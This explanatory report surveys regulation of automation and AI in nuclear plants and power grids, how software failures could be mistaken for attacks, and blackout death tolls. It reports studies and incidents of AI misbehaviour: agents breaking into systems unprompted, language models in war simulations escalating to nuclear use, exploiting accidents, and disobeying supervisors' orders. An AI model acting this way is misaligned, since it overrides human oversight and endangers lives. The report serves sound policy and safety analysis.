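The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors and the people who run them. Under section 50.54 of its regulations, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate a reactor's controls, and a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The regulations define controls as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or reactivity (the tendency of its chain reaction to speed up or slow down). Using any other equipment that could change the power requires the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. The rules therefore bar a grid company's computer from raising or lowering the output of a conventional US reactor on its own.

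Emergency shutdown, by contrast, must not wait for a person. The NRC's general design criteria require a protection system that starts automatically when the reactor approaches its limits, keeps working after any single failure and goes to a safe state if it loses power. The system must also be separate enough from the ordinary controls to still function if they fail. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that NRC regulations make compulsory, requires any protective action to run to completion once it has begun.

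Many plants use four separate channels and shut the reactor down if any two detect danger. But all four can fail together if they run the same faulty software. NRC staff review this risk under Branch Technical Position 7-19. A company has to assume that a hidden error disables the digital protection system during an accident, and show that the public would still be kept safe by a different backup, such as another type of equipment or an operator with enough time and separate controls. Since 2023, the NRC has also accepted arguments that the risk is too small to need a different backup.

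Section 73.54 requires plants to protect against cyberattacks on digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response. The NRC's accompanying guidance describes layered networks in which data may flow out of the most critical layers but not into them.

These rules would make it very hard to put a large learned model in a protection system, although none bans AI by name. The rules are looser for equipment that is not classed as safety-related. In August 2006, excess traffic on a plant network at Browns Ferry in Alabama disabled the controllers of both recirculation pumps at one reactor, and operators shut the reactor down by hand.

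### What Part 53 changes

The NRC's new licensing framework, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Companies can still use the older rules instead, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Part 53 sorts plants partly by how much they rely on people in an accident. At an "interaction-dependent" plant, operators have to help bring an accident under control. A "self-reliant" plant is designed to control an accident without their help, and can employ "generally licensed" operators, who do not need individual licences from the NRC.

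People keep their formal role at both types of plant. As eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* sets out, only operators in the permitted categories may manipulate the controls. But the rules give software more freedom in load following, which means changing a reactor's output to match demand. Part 53 allows this if at least one of three things can immediately refuse a demand that might endanger the plant:

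1. An automatic protection system with stricter limits than the reactor's normal ones.
2. An automated control system.
3. A suitably licensed operator.

An outside signal could therefore change a reactor's output, with software alone deciding whether to refuse it. This is a reasonable way to protect the reactor, but it does not protect the grid. Suppose 20 reactors of 300 MW receive the same faulty signal and each cuts its output by 100 MW. Each cut could be safe for its plant, but the grid would lose 2,000 MW. If each reactor reduced its output by 5% of its capacity a minute, the total would fall by 300 MW a minute for almost seven minutes. That is slightly faster than the change on Britain's three power links that pushed the country's grid frequency just outside operational limits.

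Developers of microreactors, which typically produce up to about 20 MW, want to supervise many sites from one control centre because a full shift of operators at each site would cost too much for so little output. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* lists remote operation and smaller staffs among the approaches envisaged in Part 53. A company still has to justify its staffing plan. For interaction-dependent plants, the plan must be supported by human factors analysis, which studies what people can reliably do, according to the eCFR.

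The NRC's chairman said in ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* that the agency was also working on a separate framework for microreactors. Another proposal would let companies reuse reactor approvals and tests from the Department of Energy or the military. Experience with those reactors could provide some of the first evidence on remote operation.

A remotely supervised reactor needs a rule for what to do if it loses contact. If 100 reactors of 5 MW each shut down automatically, one communications failure could remove 500 MW from the grid. If they keep running, the grid keeps its power but nobody is supervising them. For a self-reliant design, it may be safer overall for the reactors to keep running for a limited time and then stagger their shutdowns.

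### How nuclear regulators approach AI

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI sorts uses by autonomy. At the lowest level, AI gives a person information. At higher levels, it recommends actions, then makes decisions under supervision, and finally operates with no human intervention. In 2024, Diablo Canyon in California began using generative AI to search its technical documents. This is the best-known early use at a US plant, and it falls at the lowest level.

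In September 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators recommend judging a system by its autonomy and the consequences if it fails. An AI that searches manuals would thus face very different scrutiny from one that moves control rods, even if both used the same model.

The principles do not replace any country's law, and the three countries' laws differ. US rules prescribe many details, including minimum numbers of operators at conventional plants. British law relies more on the operator to show that it has reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable. Canada combines set requirements with goals that companies can meet in different ways. The British approach may adapt more easily to a new technology, but it depends heavily on regulators who can judge whether an argument about AI is sound.

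### Who gives orders on a North American grid

The rules for North America's main grids became mandatory because of a failure that involved both software and people. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio utility. Its operators did not know the alarms had stopped working, and they did not realise how serious the situation was as power lines kept failing. About two hours after the alarms stopped, a cascade of failures cut power to around 50 million people in the US and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 with a law that made reliability standards enforceable in the US.

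Regional reliability coordinators have the highest authority and oversee wide areas. Below them are balancing authorities, which match supply with demand, and transmission operators, which run the high-voltage lines. Power stations and local network companies must follow their instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. If they cannot comply, they must report it.

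NERC, which writes the standards, defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, so if a program recommends disconnecting a line, a person has to issue the command. The people in these control rooms must hold a NERC certificate, which requires an exam and continuing training and has no equivalent for software.

Automation nevertheless does much of the routine work. Control software adjusts selected power stations every few seconds, and relays disconnect customers without human approval. The decisions reserved for humans are mainly unusual ones, such as how to reconfigure a damaged network. An AI adviser could gain a lot of influence over these decisions without any change in the law, because a certified operator who approves every recommendation in two seconds still meets the formal requirement.

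NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards cover the computers used to run the grid. Companies sort these systems by how much harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid within 15 minutes. Systems with a greater potential impact need tighter access controls and formal approval for changes. These requirements make it awkward to use an AI model that its supplier hosts in the cloud and updates every few weeks. The standards do not cover whether a model gives good advice, so a secure system could still recommend the wrong action.

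### From the 2024 white paper to the present

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. Surveys and interviews showed that some control rooms already used AI, according to the American Public Power Association, so NERC proposed questions that companies should ask before installing it rather than debating whether they should use it. The paper covered narrow systems, which do not work outside the task they were trained for. A program that predicts solar output, for example, cannot be relied on to predict wind.

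NERC's main concern was how operators and software would work together. Earlier technologies had often failed at first because their designers paid too little attention to this. NERC warned against treating "humans as hazards" to be removed from the process. It also noted that a tool that saves operators effort can cancel the benefit by distracting them and making them switch between tasks.

*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), applies the habits of high-reliability organisations to generative AI, such as deferring to experts and being reluctant to simplify complex situations. This follows the tradition of La Porte and the Berkeley researchers who disagreed with Perrow. ERCOT argued that machine learning could help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments.

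None of these documents is a reliability standard. The binding changes of 2026 mostly concern AI's electricity use, through the registration of large data centres, rather than the use of AI for advice in the control room.

### When the EU's AI Act covers infrastructure

The EU's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and robustness, and make human oversight possible. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legislators said they postponed them because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late.

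The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also changed what counts as a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

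The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, interpreted this category narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system falls within it only if the company using the system is also a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate directive. The same program could therefore be high-risk at one company but outside this category at another.

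The Commission's draft guidelines class AI that detects anomalies to monitor grid stability or shutdown procedures as high-risk. They exclude AI that forecasts demand to optimise the grid, provided that other systems handle the core safety functions. This distinction makes sense for a single forecast that an operator can check. It is less convincing for a program that controls a million chargers to save money, because the program's purpose is optimisation but its failure could help cause a blackout. The amended law gives regulators a basis for treating such a program as high-risk if its user is a critical entity. The Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

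Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A control program that a private company installs in 2027 and hardly changes could stay exempt for decades.

### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

The most direct official statement about AI and machinery is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. It also lists a greater risk of cascading failure, because AI can couple actions more tightly.

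CISA and its partners do not reject AI in industrial plants. They describe small predictive models running in local controllers, and language models running mostly in business systems. They recommend limiting how much AI can actively control without a person involved, sending data out of the plant instead of giving the AI permanent access to it, and returning to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI fails. They also want buyers to be able to switch off AI features that suppliers build into equipment.

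When AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. Operators who depend on AI may also lose the skills they need to take over. Wills, in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*, advises plant owners to establish before installation whether the system only makes recommendations or can influence controls.

On 1 May 2026, agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) followed with guidance on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations already seem to be using them for riskier tasks than the guidance advises.

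The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and they want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They describe a hypothetical cascade in which a small flaw makes agents repeatedly replan and pass tasks to one another until computing resources run short. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. Their proposed defences include separating agents from one another, limiting their permissions and keeping the ability to return to an earlier version.

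Two of the recommendations have weaknesses when many agents are involved. One is to have agents check each other's work, which helps much less if they run on the same model and miss the same errors. The other is to sort actions by their potential impact. Starting one car charger is a low-impact action, but if 200,000 agents each start one at the same moment, they add 1,400 MW of demand that nobody would have been asked to approve.

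The documents differ greatly in legal force:

| Document | Status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| NRC regulations, including IEEE 603 | Binding | Reactor owners |
| Branch Technical Position 7-19 | Guidance for NRC reviewers | Nobody, but applicants have to justify other methods |
| Joint nuclear principles of 2024 | Advice | Nobody |
| NERC reliability standards | Binding | Companies on NERC's register |
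| NERC white paper on AI | Advice | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Binding, for infrastructure from December 2027 | Providers and users of high-risk systems |
| European Commission's draft guidelines | Interpretation | Nobody |
| CISA's principles and the Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Nobody |

A company breaks no law by ignoring advice, but insurers, courts and customers may still treat that advice as a measure of reasonable care, and a utility can write it into a contract.

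### Fleets with a power station's effect

The largest gap in the rules concerns companies that control many small devices. NERC's cybersecurity standards impose stricter duties on a control centre that runs 1,500 MW or more of generation on one grid. About 214,000 car chargers at 7 kW each draw that much power. But the standards mainly cover equipment on the high-voltage grid, and chargers, home batteries and heat pumps connect to local networks. A company that runs these devices can control as much power as a large plant produces without certified operators, a duty to follow a grid operator's instructions, or a review of what happens if its software fails.

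The gap is narrower in some places. The EU directive on critical entities lists companies that provide aggregation, demand response or storage, so a government can designate a large fleet operator as critical. Britain plans to license companies that control chargers and heat pumps, and has also proposed cybersecurity duties for those that control 300 MW or more of smart appliances, or about 43,000 chargers.

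Cybersecurity duties address only part of the problem, because a fleet can disturb a grid without an attack. An aggregator could follow every security rule and still start charging all its cars at 00:30. Rules for fleets would need to cover how fast the total load may change, what devices do when they lose contact, and how many may receive a software update at once. It would make sense to base these duties on how many megawatts a company can add or remove within a minute, whatever devices it controls. Ten companies just under a megawatt threshold could still use the same software, so grid operators would also need to know which companies share control programs.

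### Should the limits be looser?

The need for speed is a good reason to automate, but not necessarily to use AI. Operators had no time to approve each response during the Iberian blackout, but conventional automatic equipment can provide the voltage control that was missing. The law already permits that kind of automation and requires it in a reactor's protection system.

Human error is a stronger argument. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically, but operators misread the state of the reactor and reduced the flow. Part of the core melted. A system that could have stopped them would have helped. But one of the signals that misled them was a light suggesting that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and an AI relying on that light might have made the same mistake. In Ohio in 2003, grid operators misunderstood the state of the grid because software had failed.

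Strict limits also do harm when they keep out useful tools. An AI that warns of a dangerous voltage rise ten minutes early could prevent a blackout, but a utility might not install it if approval takes five years. This is a good reason to speed up approval for systems that can only advise, or that can only move equipment towards a safe state.

The case for letting a general-purpose agent override protection systems or issue instructions across a grid is much weaker. Engineers have no accepted way to show that such an agent will behave well in rare emergencies, and a mistake could repeat wherever the same model is used. Human operators may be slower and sometimes wrong, but operators at 50 companies are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time unless their screens all show the same false information.

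## Could a civilian software failure be mistaken for an attack?

People have blamed foreign hackers for a broken water pump, an employee's visit to Yahoo and a national blackout, but no government seems to have retaliated over any of them. A software failure would be much more dangerous during a crisis between nuclear-armed countries, when officials already expect an attack. All the evidence on how AI would behave in such a crisis comes from simulations.

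### Four steps from outage to conflict

For a civilian software failure to start or widen a war, four things have to happen:

1. The failure resembles sabotage, for example because many sites stop working at once.
2. Some country or group has an obvious motive and the ability to cause it.
3. Leaders feel they have to act before investigators know the cause.
4. The other side sees the response as unprovoked aggression and responds in turn.

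A collective failure among software agents could easily look like a coordinated attack, because a shared fault hits many sites at once. AI agents could make the resemblance even closer. In 2026, some broke into real systems that nobody had told them to attack. After an incident like that, investigators would find evidence of a real intrusion in the logs, even though no government was behind it.

An outage looks more suspicious to officials who already expect an attack. Suppose an outage has features that are ten times as common in attacks as in accidents, which multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. If one in 1,000 large outages in quiet times is an attack, the chance that this one is an attack rises to only about 1%. If officials in a crisis already think the chance is one in ten, the same evidence raises it to about 53%.

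If shared software makes accidental simultaneous failures more common, such failures should count for less as evidence of an attack. Officials who still rely on older experience would then suspect attacks too often.

### Why the cause takes so long to find

Engineers can often say within hours which equipment failed, but ruling out an attack takes much longer. They have to examine every system an intruder could have used, and some of the records may belong to suppliers or not exist. Restoring service can also destroy evidence, because the quickest repair is often to wipe a computer and start again. An internet address shows where a connection came from, but investigators still have to find out who made it and why.

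Governments can take months to formally attribute even a real attack with an obvious suspect. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the US company Viasat. Ukraine's military used the network, as did a German manufacturer, which lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The US, the UK and the EU publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days later. The attack also gave governments a reason to see the next unexplained communications failure as the start of an invasion.

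A supplier that recognises its own mistake, as CrowdStrike did in 2024, can quickly end suspicion of an attack. In an emergent failure, each company may find that its own program worked correctly, so none has a mistake to admit. A denial from the suspected country doesn't help much either, since a guilty government would probably also deny responsibility.

### Three false alarms

On 10 November 2011, an Illinois state terrorism centre reported that someone using a Russian internet address had broken into a water utility's control system and switched it on and off until a pump burned out. According to its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, learned of the claim six days later and sent staff to the site. On 23 November, it announced that neither it nor the FBI had found evidence of an intrusion. The pump failure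 had not affected any customers.

The login from a Russian address was made by Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who was on holiday there with his family. The utility had phoned him in June to ask for help with some data. When the pump failed months later, a repairman found the login in the records. Investigators assumed that someone had stolen Mimlitz's password, and he told the Associated Press (2011) that a quick phone call would have cleared it up. The investigators had some reason to be suspicious. The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs?* notes that concern about cybersabotage had soared after the discovery of Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.

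In Vermont, suspicion of an attack spread much faster. On the evening of 30 December 2016, the *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a utility in the state. The utility, the Burlington Electric Department, had detected suspicious traffic from one laptop when an employee went to check a Yahoo email account. The laptop was not connected to the grid's control systems. According to the public radio station WNPR, Vermont's governor and one of its senators condemned the reported hack within about two hours of publication.

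The utility corrected the story that same night, but the false version stayed online for another hour. The *Washington Post* later reported that the traffic might have had nothing to do with Russian hackers (South China Morning Post's *Malware found on US energy company laptop*). The original claim was easier to believe because the US had announced new sanctions on Russia for its cyber activities the day before (The Hill's *Washington Post corrects story on Vermont utility breach*).

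The Iberian blackout of April 2025 was far more serious, and the doubt lasted longer. Spain's prime minister said that afternoon that he was not ruling out any hypothesis. The next day, the grid operator said its preliminary analysis had found no intrusion at its control centre (Clark and Weise, 2025, *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*). A judge opened an inquiry into possible cyberterrorism anyway, according to Ara's *The National Court will investigate the blackout* (2025).

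In June 2025, Spain's government reported that its national security agencies had found no sign of foreign cyber-sabotage in the April blackout (Naharnet's *Spain says April's blackout caused by multiple technical factors, not cyberattack*). According to El Cronista, the judge did not close the case until January 2026, after concluding from the technical reports that nothing pointed to computer terrorism.

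In all three cases, people with direct access to the equipment or its records corrected the mistake, and no government was about to use force. Spain and Portugal were not in a military confrontation with a likely culprit. The cases show how quickly suspicion can form, but they are weak evidence about how leaders would behave if troops were already massing on a border.

### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

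Military warning systems provide the best record of how people respond to a false sign of attack. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow fed into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012).

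Accounts differ on how seriously the staff took it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports some scepticism from the start, partly because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. But a later release by the National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Radar sites detected no missiles, which helped expose the error.

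Another false warning came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that a faulty chip put the number 2 where messages should have shown zero missiles. The display at the US bomber command showed two missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Within minutes, officers in all the command posts decided the warning was false, because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the supposed attack followed no logical pattern. The same fault recurred three days later.

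According to Robert Gates, later US defence secretary, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski received a warning call at 3 a.m. and then another reporting 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning President Carter when a third call told him that other sensors showed no launches. The archive dates this to November 1979, but the hour and the number of missiles would also fit the false alarm caused by a faulty chip in June 1980.

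Few warnings got far through the system. Hart and Goldwater's figures cover January 1979 to June 1980:

| Type of conference | People involved | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers and NORAD's commander | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president as well | 0 |

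Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the US close to nuclear war, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment. Precautions can also alarm the other side. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and a US official would not rule out a chain reaction in which each side responded to the other's alert.

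Missiles take about 30 minutes or less to arrive, so leaders have to decide almost at once how to respond to a warning, whereas a government can wait weeks before responding to a blackout. But officers can check a missile warning against satellites and radar within minutes. No comparable sensor shows who caused a blackout, so leaders can use the extra time only if they are willing to wait without knowing who was responsible.

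### Entangled command systems

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argues that accidental nuclear war becomes more likely when the same satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country might attack one of these systems just to win a conventional battle, but its opponent could mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a country fears that it will soon lose its ability to limit the harm from a nuclear attack and feels pressure to act first. Spying can also create danger if the target finds an intruder in a warning system and can't tell whether the intruder wants to gather information or disable the system.

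Acton's argument concerns systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces, so it applies to a civilian software failure only if the failure reaches those military systems or appears to threaten them. That is possible because armed forces depend on civilian services. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that 31 of the Defense Department's 34 most critical assets relied on the commercial grid as their main source of electricity. Armed forces also send much of their data over commercial cables and satellites.

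Most critical sites have generators, and nuclear forces have communication links designed to survive an attack. A civilian outage is therefore more likely to disrupt repairs, supplies and routine messages than to stop anyone from detecting missiles. The greater danger is that a commander might mistake an ordinary fault for the start of an attack, for example if a naval base lost its commercial power and data links while hostile ships were nearby. Backup power and independent links would give the commander time to find the cause.

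### Why cyberattacks rarely lead to war

Governments have seldom responded to real cyberattacks with military force, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they would do so after mistaking a civilian software failure for an attack. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas's hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

Public opinion may help to explain this restraint. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks to Americans, varying the means. Even when the damage was the same, people were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. This reluctance could also protect against mistakes, because people respond to what they believe happened. If they wrongly thought hackers had caused a blackout, they might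 still oppose an airstrike.

The survey is less informative about a failure whose cause is in doubt, because respondents were told that an attack had occurred and did not have to judge whether it was real. They were also members of the public, not leaders being urged by a general to act. The firebreak would also offer little protection if people mistook the failure for physical sabotage or the start of an invasion.

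Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan offer a different explanation in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A serious cyberattack can take months to prepare and needs access to a particular target, which the target can cut off by fixing the flaw that allows it. Its effects are hard to predict and often limited. A government that wants to escalate in a crisis may therefore have no suitable cyberattack ready.

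Those limits don't apply to accidents. A software failure needs no preparation, it can affect far more places than a cautious attacker would choose, and nobody can call it off as part of a deal. But a government that mistook the failure for an attack would face the same limits if it tried to retaliate with a cyberattack. It might have to choose between waiting and using conventional weapons, and the historical record suggests that it would usually wait.

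Automation could weaken this restraint. An essay from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes a hypothetical case in which two countries' AI agents learn that aggressive tactics work best, both for breaking into networks and for defending them. Without human oversight, each side's agents could then provoke the other's into stronger attacks. People would lose the time in which they have usually chosen not to respond.

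### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by putting them in charge of eight fictional countries. In each simulation, one model played all eight for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. Each model played each of three scenarios ten times. All five escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace over the whole period.

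GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%. One scenario began with a cyberattack by one country on another, which had no consistent effect on escalation. Average escalation scores were higher than in the neutral scenario for two of the four safety-trained models and lower for the other two.

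Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, staged 21 crises between two nuclear powers, played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, the models predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and none chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

Payne's experiment is the most relevant of these to a misread software failure because it included accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the change was accidental. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened when an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Some models also tried to gain an advantage from an accident by letting their opponent think they were reckless.

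GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result is a reason to test models under time pressure as well as without it.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though threats of nuclear force made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

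Part of the gap between the two results comes from what they count. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players each making a choice every turn. If each of those roughly 31 choices had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest probably comes from differences in the models and the game design. Payne's games ended with a winner, and some prompts told a player that its opportunity might not come again.

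The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the US, which might partly reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models faced the same nuclear choice in different languages. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

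Human supervision may not be enough if a model can act by itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises simulations by Xu and others of 12 models, in which models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

None of these results measures how likely a real command system is to start a war. The countries were often fictional, the models had no real forces, and most of the experiments left out the officers, legal advisers and independent sensors that could help check a recommendation. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their questions did not include the option to ask for more information, which is essential when nobody knows what caused an outage. A more useful experiment would present a blackout with an unknown cause, let the model wait for evidence, and measure how its advice changed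 the decisions of experienced officers.

### Where humans must decide

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and included no means of checking compliance. Jensen and colleagues count some form of this commitment from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea.

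The commitments would still allow a president to make the final decision personally after reading an AI system's mistaken claim that a blackout was an attack. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further by promising to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. That wording covers the analysis as well as the order, but it doesn't specify how closely the human must check the software's output.

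Rules for other weapons are looser. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. No comparable international commitment seems to exist for cyber operations, where a mistaken response could begin within seconds.

After the false warnings of June 1980, the US bomber command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors before alerting crews. The equivalent for a suspected cyberattack would be to have engineers confirm the cause from the failed equipment before anyone retaliates. None of the nuclear commitments requires leaders to wait for that confirmation.

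## How many people could an infrastructure failure kill?

Blackouts of about a day or less led to roughly 90 deaths in New York City in 2003 and perhaps 170 in Spain in 2025. Hurricane Maria, which left much of Puerto Rico without electricity for months, led to about 3,000 deaths. AI agents caused none of these outages, but people without power face the same dangers whatever the cause. No recorded blackout has come close to the ten million deaths that would clearly count as a global catastrophe.

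### How outages kill

A blackout stops air conditioners and electric heaters, and most gas boilers too, because their pumps and controls need electricity. It also stops ventilators and oxygen machines in people's homes. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electrical medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

Some people die from what they use to cope with a power outage. Generators and charcoal grills can fill rooms with carbon monoxide, and candles can start fires. Such hazards accounted for four of the eight officially reported deaths in the Iberian blackout, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026).

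Most of the deaths look ordinary, however. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that accidental deaths in New York rose by 122% during the 2003 blackout and deaths from disease by only 25%. Disease still accounted for most of the extra deaths because it normally kills far more people than accidents do. Fox News reports that 38 of the 90 extra deaths came from heart and circulatory disease and only 12 from accidents. Ambulances were slow, mobile phones failed for part of the blackout, and many high-rise flats had no running water. A death certificate is unlikely to mention the blackout if someone has a heart attack after climbing 20 flights of stairs.

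A power cut becomes more dangerous as reserves run out. Batteries in medical devices and phone masts typically last hours. Water towers may keep the taps running for a day or so, and hospital generators often have fuel for a few days. Fuel deliveries can keep generators running longer, but filling stations need electricity for their pumps. Patients with kidney failure usually need dialysis three times a week.

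A month after the hurricane in Puerto Rico, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had their power back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. Dialysis centres appear to have lacked generator fuel, clean water and working telephones, and some had to bring in equipment from the mainland.

### Four outages compared

An official count includes only deaths that somebody has individually linked to the disaster. An excess-death estimate compares all deaths with the number expected from earlier years. It can therefore include deaths that the official count misses, such as a fatal heart attack while climbing the stairs during a blackout, but it doesn't show which deaths were extra.

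| Outage | People affected | Time without power | Official deaths | Excess deaths | Excess deaths per million people per day without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, August 2003 | about 8 million | about a day | 6 | about 90 | about 11 |
| Texas, February 2021 | over 4.5 million | up to four days | 246 | 702 (426 to 978) | about 40 |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | about 3.3 million | 84 days on average by the end of 2017 | 64 at first | 2,975 | about 11 |
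| Spain, April 2025 | about 47 million | about 10 hours | 7 | 167 (28 to 300) | about 9 |

The official Texas toll comes from Svitek (2022), and the estimate of excess deaths comes from BuzzFeed News (2021), which counted only the week ending 20 February. Portugal had one official death and no clear excess, so the table leaves it out.

The last column is a rough calculation from the others. The Texas rate assumes that everyone affected lost power for four days and that all the excess deaths were among them. In some accounts, the 4.5 million are homes and businesses rather than people, which would cut the rate to around 15.

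The daily death rate was no higher in Puerto Rico than in New York, even though Puerto Rico's outage lasted months. But Puerto Ricans received generators, fuel and medical supplies from outside, and many left for the mainland. The comparison suggests that outside help can keep the daily death rate from rising during a long outage, so the rate could rise if every region needed help at once.

Puerto Rico's toll is uncertain. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a range of 793 to 8,498. The range is wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the hurricane. The figure of 2,975 comes from a government-commissioned study of six months of death records (GW Today's *GW Researchers* (2018)). That figure is probably more reliable, and it falls within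 the survey's range.

The Spanish estimate is also uncertain. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated a similar 147 excess deaths over three days, but with a range from −35 to 330. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess over the whole week, possibly because some of the people who died were so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway.

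### Storm or blackout?

In Texas and Puerto Rico, bad weather killed people directly as well as cutting off their power. The Texas records allow a rough separation of the two. Of the 246 official deaths there, Insurance Journal (2022) attributes 161 to hypothermia, 25 to existing illnesses made worse, 19 to carbon monoxide and 10 to fires. The other 31 people died on dangerous roads or from falls and other injuries, so at most 215 deaths could be due to lost power, and some of those people might have frozen even with power.

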